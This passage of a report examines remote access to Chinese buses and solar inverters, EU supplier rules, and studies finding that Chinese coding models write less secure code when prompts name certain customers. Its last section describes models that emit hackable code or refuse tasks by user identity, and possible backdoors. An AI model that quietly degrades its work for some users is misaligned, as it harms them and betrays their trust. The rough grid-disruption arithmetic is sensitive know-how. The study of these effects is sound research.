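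Singapore's transport authority gave a similar assurance, saying that its twenty Yutong buses could not receive over-the-air updates. In January 2026 a minister told parliament that authorised staff had to update the country's public buses on site through a cable, and that independent technical assessments were under way. If Singapore publishes these, they could be more informative than the British and Danish reviews. Singapore has meanwhile ordered 100 more electric buses from a consortium that includes Yutong.

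### Norway's choice

Countries with which Norway has no security cooperation supplied virtually none of its new buses in 2018, but 41 percent in 2024 and 65 percent in 2025, according to government figures reported by magyarbusz.info (2026). Buses from these countries make up about 19 percent of the 12,603 now registered, and the roads administration expects that share to reach around 60 percent by 2033 if nothing changes.

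The government has not banned the buses, but in August 2026 it proposed security guidance for the counties and other public bodies that buy bus services. Norway requires public buyers to choose zero-emission buses, and the government also proposed an exemption that would let them buy buses with exhaust emissions where security requires it. Ruter's communications director, Elisabeth Skarsbø Moen, told Viseth that electric buses are hard to get in Europe and that European manufacturers expect the market to work better in two to five years. A diesel bus with no remote connection would be less exposed to interference by its supplier, but it would need fuel that might be scarce in a war.

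The consultation closed on 19 November. The transport ministry has also ordered a project on technical measures for buses already in service (Samferdselsdepartementet, *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18*, 2026). That work may matter more in the short run, since buses bought last year will probably run for at least a decade.

### Driver assistance and robotaxis

Ruter says that its buses now have about the functionality of a car from 2016, and warns that they will become harder to secure as manufacturers add driver assistance and eventually make them autonomous. A system that brakes for a pedestrian has to connect a camera to a computer and the computer to the brakes, so cameras that once only recorded passengers or traffic become part of the controls. A driverless bus may also need outside help when it meets something it cannot handle. An operator could then no longer put one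 firewall in front of a few critical functions without disrupting the bus, because the firewall would block some messages the bus needed.

Evidence from cars, which are further along this path, supports the warning. *Hacking infotainment systems in BYD and Lynk&Co cars* (Laskov, 2026) describes research published in November 2026 on three Chinese cars. The researchers manipulated driver-assistance functions after hacking only the operating system of the infotainment unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen. They also intercepted data passing between the car and its maker's cloud service. The researchers were outsiders and did not use a supplier's access, but their attacks show that an infotainment unit can affect how a car drives.

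A demonstration for the Australian television programme Four Corners is harder to interpret. According to Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026), the security firm set out to simulate the access a maker has to its vehicles and show how someone could abuse it. The firm assumed that access from the start and did not try to gain it. BYD objected that the hacker had tapped into the vehicle's wiring, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says 'Hacker' Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026). The objection has some force, because what a person can do with physical access to the wiring is poor evidence of what BYD can do from China. On the scale used here, the demonstration illustrates possible access, while Ruter's test went a step further.

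Inspecting such a vehicle thoroughly takes far more work than Ruter's test did. *Lion Cage*, by Indstøy and Tjomsland, describes a Norwegian project in which about ten experts collected data on a single Chinese electric car, a NIO ES8, for two and a half years. A city could not repeat that for every model it buys, let alone for every update. Moen told Viseth that Ruter's tests had found less data-sharing in buses than in cars, and that anyone looking for naivety should look at the cars Norwegians drive.

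Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, increase this dependence. WeRide, a Chinese company, began running them commercially in Abu Dhabi in November 2025. The following month, a power cut in San Francisco showed how many such vehicles can fail together. Traffic lights went out, robotaxis run by the American company Waymo stopped in the streets, and Waymo suspended its service. The company said its cars can cross junctions where the lights are out but sometimes send requests for confirmation to remote staff, and that a surge in these requests had caused delays.

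The episode is evidence of dependence rather than sabotage, because nobody had attacked the cars and no foreign supplier had withdrawn anything. The cars were Jaguars assembled in Austria, but the stoppage had to do with Waymo's driving system and support staff, not the assembly line. A city that wants to know who could halt its robotaxis should therefore ask who runs the driving system before it asks who built the car. A stopped robotaxi also blocks the road until someone comes to move it, whereas the driver of a bus that loses power may be able to roll it to the kerb.

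Governments have started to restrict connected vehicles, although no one has shown a manufacturer remotely stopping a fleet. In November 2026, fourteen members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission to assess whether BYD's vehicles are a security threat and whether to restrict them, according to Gasgoo's *European Parliament Members Call for Assessment of BYD Vehicle Security Risks* (2026). The US Commerce Department had already issued a rule in January 2025 that bars the sale of passenger cars with certain Chinese- or Russian-linked software for connectivity or automated driving from the 2027 model year, and with certain connectivity hardware linked to those countries from the 2030 model year. The rule as issued does not cover heavier vehicles, such as city buses.

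## Chinese solar inverters and the EU's rules on high-risk suppliers

The worry about solar inverters comes from their number. If a manufacturer switched off one, the house would draw its power from the grid, and the owner might not notice for days. But Chinese manufacturers, led by Huawei and Sungrow, have supplied about 70 percent of Europe's inverters in recent years, and more than 200 gigawatts of Europe's solar capacity now runs through Chinese inverters, according to *EU curbs on Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*, a June 2026 Reuters analysis by Abnett, Twidale and Chestney.

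### What an inverter does and who connects to it

Solar panels produce direct current, which flows one way, but homes and the grid use alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. An inverter converts direct current into alternating current. It also regulates the flow of power, monitors for faults and coordinates with batteries, car chargers and heat pumps, according to the International Energy Agency's commentary *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026). Batteries and many wind turbines need inverters too.

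Most modern inverters are online. Typically, a small plug-in device sends readings over Wi-Fi or the mobile network to a cloud service, through which both the owner and the manufacturer can monitor, control and update the equipment, according to the security company Forescout's *SUN:DOWN* (2025). Owners can check on a phone how much power their roof is producing, and manufacturers can diagnose faults and install new software without a visit. Energy-management software also connects to the inverter, because it has to change the inverter's settings to control when a battery charges or a house sells power.

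Remote shutdown also has legitimate uses, such as protecting people or stabilizing the grid. Christoph Podewils, head of the European Solar Manufacturing Council (ESMC), told DW, "All inverter companies, they do have something like a kill switch" (*Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk*, 2026). The ESMC's members compete with Chinese manufacturers, but his remark applies to the members too.

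None of this requires AI. Energy-management software may use a model to forecast sunshine, demand or prices, and a supplier that tampered with the forecasts could make thousands of batteries charge at the wrong moment, but no such case is publicly known. People who look for flaws do use AI. pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026) reports that a team from Jakkaru used models such as Google's Gemini Pro to reverse-engineer the software of microinverters, small units that serve one panel or a few. The team could then impersonate a legitimate device, and the serial numbers were fairly easy to guess because they ran in sequence. A manufacturer would not need to exploit a weakness as these outsiders did.

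### Three hundred thousand roofs

Electricity supply has to match demand from second to second. When a large power station fails, the frequency of the alternating current starts to fall from its normal 50 hertz, and plants and batteries held in reserve raise their output within seconds to stop the fall. Grid operators in continental Europe size this reserve for a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors.

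A home inverter might be rated at 10 kilowatts, so 300,000 of them would have to stop at once to equal the 3,000-megawatt loss. Those 3,000 megawatts are only 1.5 percent of the 200 gigawatts that run through Chinese inverters.

This calculation assumes that every inverter is working at full power, which rarely happens. At half power the attacker would need 600,000 inverters, and at night the attack would not work with solar inverters alone. The attacker would need fewer inverters if they controlled batteries. Switching a battery from supplying 10 kilowatts to drawing 10 kilowatts shifts the balance between supply and demand by 20 kilowatts, so 150,000 inverters would be enough, and they would also work at night.

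Losing 3,000 megawatts would not by itself black out Europe, because the reserve exists to absorb a loss of that size. If the loss were greater, automatic systems would cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. To cause a blackout, an attacker would therefore need to take out much more than 3,000 megawatts or strike when the grid was already short of power. Experts told Reuters that control of 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption, whereas Podewils puts the figure at about 10 gigawatts, the output of a million home inverters at full power. Neither estimate comes with published calculations.

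A hacker would also have to get many inverter models, running different software versions, to accept the same command within a few seconds, and could hardly rehearse without someone noticing. A large manufacturer would have a much easier time because it already knows where its devices are, holds the keys that authenticate its updates, and could schedule a shutdown weeks ahead for a sunny noon. The sum is therefore a better guide to what a large supplier could do than to what an intruder could.

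### The reports of hidden radios

In May 2025, Reuters, in a report republished in full by TechCentral, said that American experts who take apart grid equipment to check its security had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. One source said similar devices, including mobile radios, had been found in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. According to the report, utilities usually put a firewall between their inverters and China, which a separate radio would bypass.

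The report relied on two unnamed people, who would not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices they had found. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "distorting and smearing China's infrastructure achievements", and Huawei, which had left the American inverter market in 2019, declined to comment. The US Department of Energy neither confirmed nor denied the discovery, but said that manufacturers often failed to document what their products could do and that undocumented functions might not be malicious. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the report "short on fact and long on innuendo" (Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*).

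That August, an internal advisory at the US Department of Transportation recommended scanning solar-powered highway equipment, including traffic cameras, for hidden radios. Uri Sadot, who runs the solar security firm SolarDefend, complained to pv magazine that the advisory did not make clear which equipment was suspect or whether anyone had found anything. He said nobody had published a documented teardown of an inverter with an illicit radio inside, so "the burden of proof has not yet been met". But he had warned in the original Reuters report that someone who controlled enough home inverters could do catastrophic harm to a grid.

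The best evidence, from January 2026, goes against the American reports of hidden devices. The US Department of Energy told companies in the sector that its national laboratories had inspected about 30 inverters and found two whose communications differed from the official documents. It judged both differences unintentional and harmless, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). It also explained that such mismatches can arise because documents often list only the communication features that the manufacturer has switched on. A suspicious find in Denmark had seemed to support the American reports, but it turned out to be unrelated to solar equipment.

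Thirty inverters is a small sample. If one model in a hundred contained a hidden radio, laboratories testing 30 models chosen at random would have about a 74 percent chance of finding none. If one in ten did, the chance would fall to about 4 percent. The inspection therefore makes a widespread practice unlikely but is only weak evidence against a rare one. The hidden radios count as possible access at most, based on the evidence published so far.

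Secret parts may also be irrelevant. Sadot noted that a manufacturer that wants to control a large amount of solar power doesn't need them, because the inverters on homes and small businesses are built to be serviced over the internet. This ordinary access is undisputed, and no teardown would reveal it as a fault.

### The inverters that stopped in America

In November 2024, some American owners of inverters made by Deye, a Chinese manufacturer, found that the devices had stopped working and showed an error message telling them to contact their dealer. Deye told heise online (*Photovoltaics*) that only "a few inverters" had shown the message and that it "has not remotely controlled or affected the devices in any way". The company said these models lacked an American safety certificate and that its contracts forbade distributors to sell them in the United States. It said the inverters regularly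 check whether they are authorised and automatically display a warning if the check fails.

The American company Sol-Ark, which sells inverters containing Deye's hardware and software, blamed unauthorised sales of Deye-branded inverters and said it had no control over Deye's actions. Sol-Ark offered the affected households discounted replacements.

BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reports that only inverters not connected to the internet would keep working, which seems inconsistent with Deye's account. If the report is right, the check depended on something outside the device, and whoever controlled that could decide which inverters ran. Deye also said the trouble was confined to the United States, but BornCity's headline includes the UK and Pakistan.

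This is demonstrated access, because a mechanism the manufacturer had built in stopped equipment that customers had bought. The owners could reasonably call it misuse as well, but no published log shows an order from Deye, and the reason on record is a dispute over certificates and sales territories. The case involved a few households and, as far as anyone has shown, no government. It is still more troubling than the radios, because it suggests that a commercial control can do much of what a saboteur would want. DW knew of no case in which anyone had used Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

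### Lithuania cuts the connection

Lithuania left the equipment in place but restricted the manufacturer's access to it. A law that parliament passed in November 2024 bars companies from countries that Lithuania considers threats to its national security, including China, from having remote access that would let them turn solar plants, wind farms or batteries on or off, or change their power output. The law covers installations above 100 kilowatts, according to ESMC's *Lithuanian Parliament bans remote access of companies from China*. The public broadcaster LRT (2024) reported that Lithuania had more than 1,000 solar and wind farms of that size when the law passed. New installations had to comply from May 2025 and existing ones by May 2026.

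The law does not stop anyone from buying a Chinese inverter. According to the trade magazine pv Europe, a manufacturer can still provide updates and maintenance through a third party. Oslo's transport authority wants a similar arrangement for its Chinese buses, with a local checkpoint between the supplier and the vehicles.

As in Oslo, the checkpoint may let through an update with a hidden shutdown date. The law also does not protect Lithuania against an attack through household inverters, because the 10-kilowatt models in the calculation above fall far below its 100-kilowatt threshold. A lower threshold would have covered many thousands of owners with no engineer to call on, which may be why parliament did not choose one.

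### The Commission starts with its own money

In spring 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted guidance that withholds EU funds from energy projects with inverters from high-risk suppliers. A spokeswoman said that the Commission's risk assessments had confirmed the threat of a remote shutdown "leading to countrywide blackouts" (*Midday press briefing from 04/05/2026*, 2026). An official told Pacheco that the assessments drew on classified and public evidence from several member states (*EU moves to ban high-risk inverters from China over cybersecurity threats*, 2026). China's chamber of commerce in Brussels replied that Chinese inverters had proved reliable and that the EU should remain neutral about technology.

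The guidance defines a high-risk supplier as one owned or controlled by companies registered in a country that the EU has publicly accused of malicious behaviour in cyberspace, according to pv Europe's *EU funding closed to Chinese inverters, official word pending*. The supplier's own conduct is not a criterion. The countries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and of these only China sells many inverters.

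Projects connected to the EU grid had to exclude these suppliers, except for projects already in the pipeline. To qualify for this exception, a project's backers had to notify the Commission by 1 May 2026 and submit the project for a funding decision before 1 November. Projects not connected to the EU grid have until 15 April 2027 to exclude the suppliers, with exceptions for cases such as delays of more than a year. The law firm CMS warned clients in *EU moves to restrict EU-backed financing for projects using high-risk inverters* that the limits also apply to loans from commercial banks that rely on EU-backed money.

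Developers, investors and Beijing all asked for more time. The Commission refused in September, Euronews reported in *EU Commission rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026). It said that enough inverters were available from elsewhere and that the extra cost was modest, according to Zapponini's *L'Europa non negozia con la Cina* (2026).

The policy is narrower than the term "phase-out" suggests, because inverters already installed may stay and national governments may keep buying Chinese ones with their own money. Abnett and colleagues calculated that the restriction would affect at least 14 gigawatts of new solar capacity a year, or more than a fifth of annual EU installations. A later forecast put the effect at about 14 percent of European solar demand to 2030 (*Ban on high-risk PV inverters to impact 14% of EU solar demand* (2026)).

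The restriction also falls mostly on the wrong inverters. The IEA expected it to apply directly only to large plants, which have professional operators and strict security, and to leave out most rooftops. Latvia and Estonia are exceptions, since about 70 percent of household installations there get some EU support. But the policy covers few of the 300,000 roofs, and an official conceded to Pacheco that it was only a "first step". In October 2026, an expert group advising the Commission recommended restricting components and software from high-risk suppliers in every part of the solar market, starting with small plug-in systems (*EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026)). Restricting components and software matters because European-brand inverters can contain Chinese parts or code.

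### The Cybersecurity Act revision

The Commission needs a law to apply rules beyond its own funds. On 20 January 2026 it proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would cover 18 critical sectors, including energy, transport and telecommunications. Officials call the revision CSA2.

Under the original draft, the Commission or at least three member states could request a joint assessment to identify the most important digital components in a supply chain and the threats to them. The Commission could separately designate a foreign country as a cybersecurity concern, and then list suppliers under that country's control as high-risk. Listing would automatically bar a supplier from EU funding, public procurement and technical standard-setting. The Commission could also require companies in the critical sectors to remove equipment they had bought lawfully, as the law firm Jones Day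 explains in *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026).

The assessment might have found that inverters in large solar parks were critical components. Once the Commission had designated China, it could have listed Huawei and Sungrow, and the owner of a solar park might then have been ordered to replace inverters that had never malfunctioned. The draft was most specific about mobile networks, where operators would have up to 36 months from the list's publication to remove high-risk components from key equipment.

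Governments supported the aim more than the mechanism. In a progress report of 22 May, they asked for clearer ways to identify high-risk suppliers, and several questioned whether the EU had the power to do this. At a ministers' debate on 9 June, Spain insisted that member states help define the risks, and Estonia wanted them involved in choosing the countries. France asked for proportionate measures based on a joint assessment of technical and non-technical risk. Sweden supported EU rules because the voluntary approach to 5G mobile networks had left countries doing different things, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*.

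In late November the governments reportedly gave up on designating countries because they feared that China would retaliate against their trade, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act : l’UE renoncerait à classer la Chine* (2026), which cites Politico. The law would still allow individual suppliers' equipment to be restricted or removed, and sector assessments would consider risks from foreign countries without singling one out. China's chamber of commerce welcomed the change. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, thought that not naming adversaries would weaken the EU's influence, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*. The Parliament has an equal say in the law, so this may not be the final text.

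In the original draft, a supplier was high-risk because a designated country controlled it, so the Commission would have had to make the case against China only once. Without country designation, it will probably have to make a case against each company, and companies can go to court. Huawei and Sungrow are easy to identify, but a smaller manufacturer might sell for years before anyone assessed it. The funding guidance still bases eligibility on country. Unless the Commission changes it, a Chinese company could be ineligible for EU money because of where its owners are registered and yet appear on no list under the new act. A draft reported in September would have moved the inverter rules towards individual suppliers as well (*EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026)).

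### Judging a supplier by who controls it

The European Commission argues that supply-chain security is no longer only about whether a product is technically secure, because dependence on a supplier and foreign interference are also risks. The inverter evidence supports this view. As with the buses, a German inverter and a Chinese one may have the same update channel and differ only in who could order the manufacturer to use it. China seems to reason the same way. Sadot says that Chinese rules from 2019 require a Chinese-controlled company to manage foreign-made inverters and other remotely controllable equipment on the country's grid.

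Acting on possible access is easier to defend when it costs little. The IEA estimates that choosing a non-Chinese inverter adds about €12 per kilowatt to the cost of a large solar plant in the EU, or just under 2 percent of the whole project. If all 14 gigawatts that Abnett and colleagues identified were in such plants, the extra cost would be about €170 million a year. Podewils, whose members would receive that money, calls it "an insurance fee".

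Households would pay relatively more. A 10-kilowatt system costs roughly €8,900 at the IEA's prices, and a non-Chinese inverter of the common type adds 3 to 4 percent, or about €270 to €360. For microinverters and the hybrid units that also manage a battery, the premium is around 20 percent, or nearly €1,800, which would deter some buyers.

Europe could in theory make enough inverters, since its factories have capacity for about 95 gigawatts a year and demand is about 90, but they do not always make the models that customers want. Jan Krcmar of the Czech Solar Association, whose members include Huawei, predicted that installations would fall by at least two-thirds over the next few years. That figure is hard to reconcile with a 2 percent rise in costs, though he was also considering the local technical support that Chinese companies provide.

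The objection about proof is harder to answer. The trade body SolarPower Europe complained that the Commission had given no written justification for the funding ban and had not defined its scope, according to PV Tech's *SolarPower Europe*. If the decisive evidence is classified, a company cannot rebut it. A company judged on its country of origin also cannot clear itself by writing better software or submitting to an audit, so it has less reason to do either. Excluding Chinese suppliers also doesn't fix weaknesses like the one the Jakkaru team found, which an intruder could exploit in an inverter made in any country.

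Lithuania's law avoids some of these difficulties. It also singles out companies by country, without proof against any of them, but it bars them only from remote control and still lets them sell. If the judgement about a supplier is wrong, the owner pays for a local maintenance contract instead of a new inverter. Extending such limits to household equipment would probably reduce the risk from the 200 gigawatts already installed more than any rule on new purchases, though someone would have to run the checkpoint for millions of homes.

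In the Elisa Eesti case, which involves an Estonian telecoms operator, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice argued that each member state remains responsible for protecting its national security, and that the EU has no power to determine what that requires. Her opinion does not bind the court, but governments that dislike CSA2 can cite it. Poland is already considering its own measures. Its state secretary for energy, Wojciech Wrochna, told Reuters that if there was a threat, the answer should be "a total ban".

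A national ban would avoid the legal dispute but only partly protect Poland. The continental grid runs at a single frequency, so if 300,000 inverters stopped in Germany, the frequency would fall in Warsaw too.

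## AI coding models that write weaker code for some users

The makers of buses and inverters can reach their products after delivery. A coding model, an AI model that writes software on request, could weaken a city's systems without such a connection and without ever running in the city. Suppose a firm that sells traffic systems asks a model to write the web page where engineers log in to change signal timings, and the model leaves out the check on who may change them. The page works in a demonstration, so the firm ships it. Anyone with an ordinary account can then change the timings. The system's bill of materials probably won't mention the model that wrote part of the code. Running the model on isolated machines doesn't help, because the weakness is in the code it writes, as Luria points out in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (2026), a study by the AI company Hirundo.

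A flaw like this is less useful to the model's maker than an update channel. If programmers run the model on their own machines, the maker never learns where the code ended up, and any other hacker who finds the flaw can use it too. But a government with many hackers would still benefit if a rival's software had more flaws. The Volt Typhoon group usually got in through flaws in internet-facing equipment, and weaker code in that equipment would have given it more flaws to choose from.

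Chinese open-weight models are cheap and popular. According to Luria, they made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and the makers of the American programming tool Cursor built their own coding model on one. Uren (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that Congress is investigating the use of Chinese models by Cursor, Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash.

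Three companies have tested whether Chinese models write weaker code for some customers, and all three reported that at least one model does. All three also sell security services. CrowdStrike sells protection against hackers, Booz Allen Hamilton tests AI models and works for the American government, and Hirundo modifies open-weight models to remove unwanted behaviour. These commercial interests are a good reason to check the companies' numbers, but not to dismiss them.

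### DeepSeek-R1 and the Tibetan control system

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks on topics such as databases and cryptography. It sent each task with a system prompt, the standing instruction a developer gives a model before any request. The prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, with endings that varied, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". CrowdStrike tried 121 versions of the prompt and sent each task five times with each version, producing 250 responses per version and 30,250 in all. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app cannot explain the results.

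The model wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of its responses when the prompt had no added words, and in 27.2 percent when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a rise of 8 percentage points, or 43 percent in relative terms, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 percent. The tasks stayed the same, so the result does not mean that the model wrote faulty instructions for pumps or switchgear.

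The example rests on about 20 extra vulnerable responses out of 250. If the words made no difference and the responses were independent, a gap that large would appear by chance about 3 times in 100. CrowdStrike had 120 versions to compare with the baseline, so chance alone should produce three or four such gaps. The wider pattern is better evidence. CrowdStrike reports that code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

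A second AI model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). As a check, CrowdStrike had a person score 85 responses and found the AI judge 91 percent accurate at spotting vulnerable code. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to hide a real gap in scores rather than create a false one. The judge could still have created a false gap if a name such as Tibet in the code influenced its scores too.

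CrowdStrike asked the model for a web application for a Uyghur community, and it produced one with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel but no working login, so anyone could open the panel. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found serious flaws every time. An equivalent site for a football fan club had milder flaws. The model also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after drawing up a detailed plan.

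CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that the cause might be "emergent misalignment", in which training on one subject changes a model's behaviour on others. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A model trained to comply might learn to associate the Uyghurs or Falun Gong with something bad, and then behave badly in general when those words appear. CrowdStrike had not tested this explanation.

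Earlier figures from the same company complicate the political explanation. In September 2025, The Decoder reported that the model produced flawed code about 23 percent of the time at baseline and more than 42 percent of the time for projects linked to the terrorist group Islamic State. Many governments besides Beijing oppose Islamic State, so the model may have been reacting to disreputable customers in general.

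Two researchers in MATS, a training programme for work on AI safety, tried to reproduce the effect and failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by one of them, gersonkroiz, describes four attempts. First, they tested two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. Second, they scored the answers again with simpler yes-or-no questions. Third, they ran 282 samples from a public security test and graded the results with a conventional code scanner. Fourth, they checked whether the triggers made the model a worse programmer in general. One prompt in the fourth attempt described a Falun Gong-based company that makes control software for municipal water treatment plants. The model solved the problems normally and began to refuse only when the prompt called the group terrorist.

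The failed replication is evidence against a large effect, but not against one of the size CrowdStrike reported. With 100 responses per version, a test has only about a 3 in 10 chance of detecting a rise in vulnerable code from 19 to 27 percent. With 282, it has nearly a 2 in 3 chance. The researchers had no security background, and CrowdStrike had left out details of its design that they needed. Their judge also rated 85 percent of the baseline code vulnerable, compared with CrowdStrike's 19 percent, so the two teams were probably measuring different things.

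### Booz Allen's 130 percent

For *What's in America's Code?* (2026), Booz Allen tested four newer Chinese models (Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in May 2026. The test had eight tasks. In four, the model wrote a program from scratch, such as a payment page or an administrator's console. In three, it added a feature to an existing program, and in the last it looked for ten security flaws that the testers had planted.

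Booz Allen varied the customer in two ways. The first was a phrase at the end of the system prompt, as in CrowdStrike's test. The 27 variants included a US federal agency, an American power-grid operator, the Chinese central government and a local restaurant. The second was a longer description of the user, with five versions. These personas are harder to compare. The American one worked on classified systems under named security standards and took pride in "hardened" code, while the neutral one was described only as a senior software engineer. A difference in results between the two could come from the security details rather than from nationality.

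The headline result comes from the short phrases, so it avoids that problem. When the prompt named a US federal agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 percent. MiniMax's score rose by 20 percent and DeepSeek's by 5 percent, while Kimi's did not change and Claude's fell by 18 percent. The score is Booz Allen's own composite measure, so a rise of 130 percent does not mean that attackers could break into 2.3 times as many programs. The charts don't show a separate result for the power-grid operator, the most relevant customer here.

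Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of the experiment's 3,389 runs (30 percent) for vulnerabilities. If the scored runs were spread evenly, each model would have about 200, and each of its 27 variants would have fewer than eight. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, so the headline comparison may be based on more runs than that.

The technical appendix attributes the missing runs to refusals. But if a model refuses some customers more than others, the remaining programs may not be comparable, because the refused requests might have produced the worst code, or the best. Refusals also seem too rare to explain the missing runs. On mock government tasks chosen to offend Beijing, the models' refusal rates ranged from 2 to 80 percent and averaged less than 50 percent. Requests from restaurants and fan clubs should have been refused even less often.

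The same chart contradicts another statement in the appendix. Booz Allen gave the models pairs of tasks that differed only in the country involved, such as a tool to detect Chinese state hackers and one to detect Russian state hackers. This is a good design because a model that refuses only one version is reacting to the country rather than to military work. Booz Allen reports that every Chinese model refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian one "in all cases". But two of the five models in the chart refused 8 percent of the time or less, and only one of the five is American. At least one Chinese model must therefore have accepted most of the tasks that, according to the text, it always refused. The published rates suggest that the tendency to refuse varies widely between models.

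Booz Allen says that no model inserted a backdoor and that it has no proof anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. It calls the results "a snapshot in time from a single experiment". It nonetheless recommends banning Chinese models from American government and critical infrastructure. It also says the United States needs better ways to test foreign models, a field in which Booz Allen has invested.

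### Seventy percent against fifty-nine

Hirundo's study, published in October 2026, is narrower and in some ways better designed. It used a single task from BaxBench, a public benchmark that attacks each finished program with ready-made exploits. The task was to write a web service that lets people open an account and keep a secret in it. Hirundo counted a program as hackable only if at least one attack worked, so the result did not depend on an AI judge's opinion. It asked a small version of Qwen3-Coder to build the service 190 times each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group, and 380 times for neutral customers.

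Attacks succeeded against 70 percent of the programs written for the American contractor and 59 percent of those written for the Chinese contractor, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), from the news site anoni.net. The gap is 11 percentage points, so about 11 more programs in every 100 were hackable when the customer was American, on top of the 59 that would have been hackable anyway. The 19 percent in Hirundo's announcement is the relative difference (11 divided by 59). *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) described the code as "19% more likely to be hackable", which a reader could easily take for a gap of 19 points.

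Hirundo also reported that nearly half of the Hong Kong group's programs let any logged-in user read everyone's secrets, compared with about a third of the neutral customers'. Asking for secure code evidently did not help the American contractor. In a smaller batch of prompts that included this request, 74 percent of the contractor's programs were hackable, against 59 percent for neutral customers.

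All three gaps were statistically significant in Hirundo's tests, but each uses a different comparison: American against Chinese, Hong Kong against neutral, and American against neutral with a security instruction. Significance tests are less convincing if a company chooses three comparisons from a larger set after seeing the data. Hirundo also chose the task because it had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks, so the average gap across ordinary programming work is probably smaller. As of 1 November, Anoni.net had found no outside replication and no response from Alibaba's Qwen team.

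Hirundo then retrained the model to remove its political alignment, using a method it calls behavioural unlearning, which targets one kind of behaviour. On Hirundo's own set of 500 political questions, the share of answers that were censored, biased or propagandist fell from 46.6 to 4 percent. The three gaps in code security were no longer significant. Uren notes that the "westernised" model wrote equally secure code for American and Chinese contractors, but that the code was still poor.

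Luria concludes that the weakness lies in the model's weights (its parameters). That is almost certainly right, but Hirundo did not need the retraining to show it, because it had already run the model on its own machines and changed only the prompt. It is harder to tell whether political training caused the weakness, because retraining changes many weights at once and could have disturbed the gap for unrelated reasons. Hirundo could have checked this by retraining a second copy on a non-political subject and seeing whether the gap survived. A gap that is no longer significant may also have shrunk to a size too small to detect with 190 programs. One gap, between the American contractor and neutral customers, remained significant after retraining, and Hirundo interprets it as a response to the type of organisation rather than the country.

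The retraining cannot reveal intent either, since it could remove a planted behaviour as well as an accidental one. Hirundo admits it cannot tell whether anyone created the gap on purpose, yet Luria calls the previous studies early evidence of backdoors. Uren objects that CrowdStrike had proposed an accidental cause.

### Intent, training, wording or chance

The case for intent is that the customers who got weaker code were mostly ones Beijing dislikes. But a saboteur would probably have done it differently. A gap of 11 points on top of a 59 percent failure rate gives an attacker little that careless programming doesn't already provide, and outsiders could detect it by changing one phrase. Researchers have deliberately trained models to write flawed code only when a chosen trigger appears, with much more dependable results. Kimi's unchanged score also weighs against state direction, because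 Moonshot is subject to the same Chinese laws as Alibaba. None of this rules out intent, and a weak effect would be easier to deny.

A side effect of political training seems more plausible. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces geopolitical bias in language models to post-training, the later stage at which a developer teaches a model how to respond. The effect differed between Chinese laboratories. An older Qwen model strongly favoured China over the United States and Japan, but favoured it much less over Indonesia and Venezuela, whereas a model from the GLM family leaned slightly against China. The bias also appeared in questions that were not politically charged, so it might conceivably affect code. Such an effect would fit Booz Allen's finding that Qwen3-Coder reacted strongly and Kimi did not react at all. But the paper measured which countries the models favoured, not how secure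 their code was, and nobody has yet shown how one leads to the other.

Models also react to wording unrelated to politics. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports that particular elements of a prompt, and their position in it, significantly affect how often open models write insecure code. The words "defence contractor" might lead a model to attempt more elaborate code, with more places to make a mistake. Hirundo's comparison of American and Chinese contractors controls for this fairly well, because its two prompts differ only in the country named. Booz Allen's comparison does not, because one prompt names a federal agency and the other names no customer.

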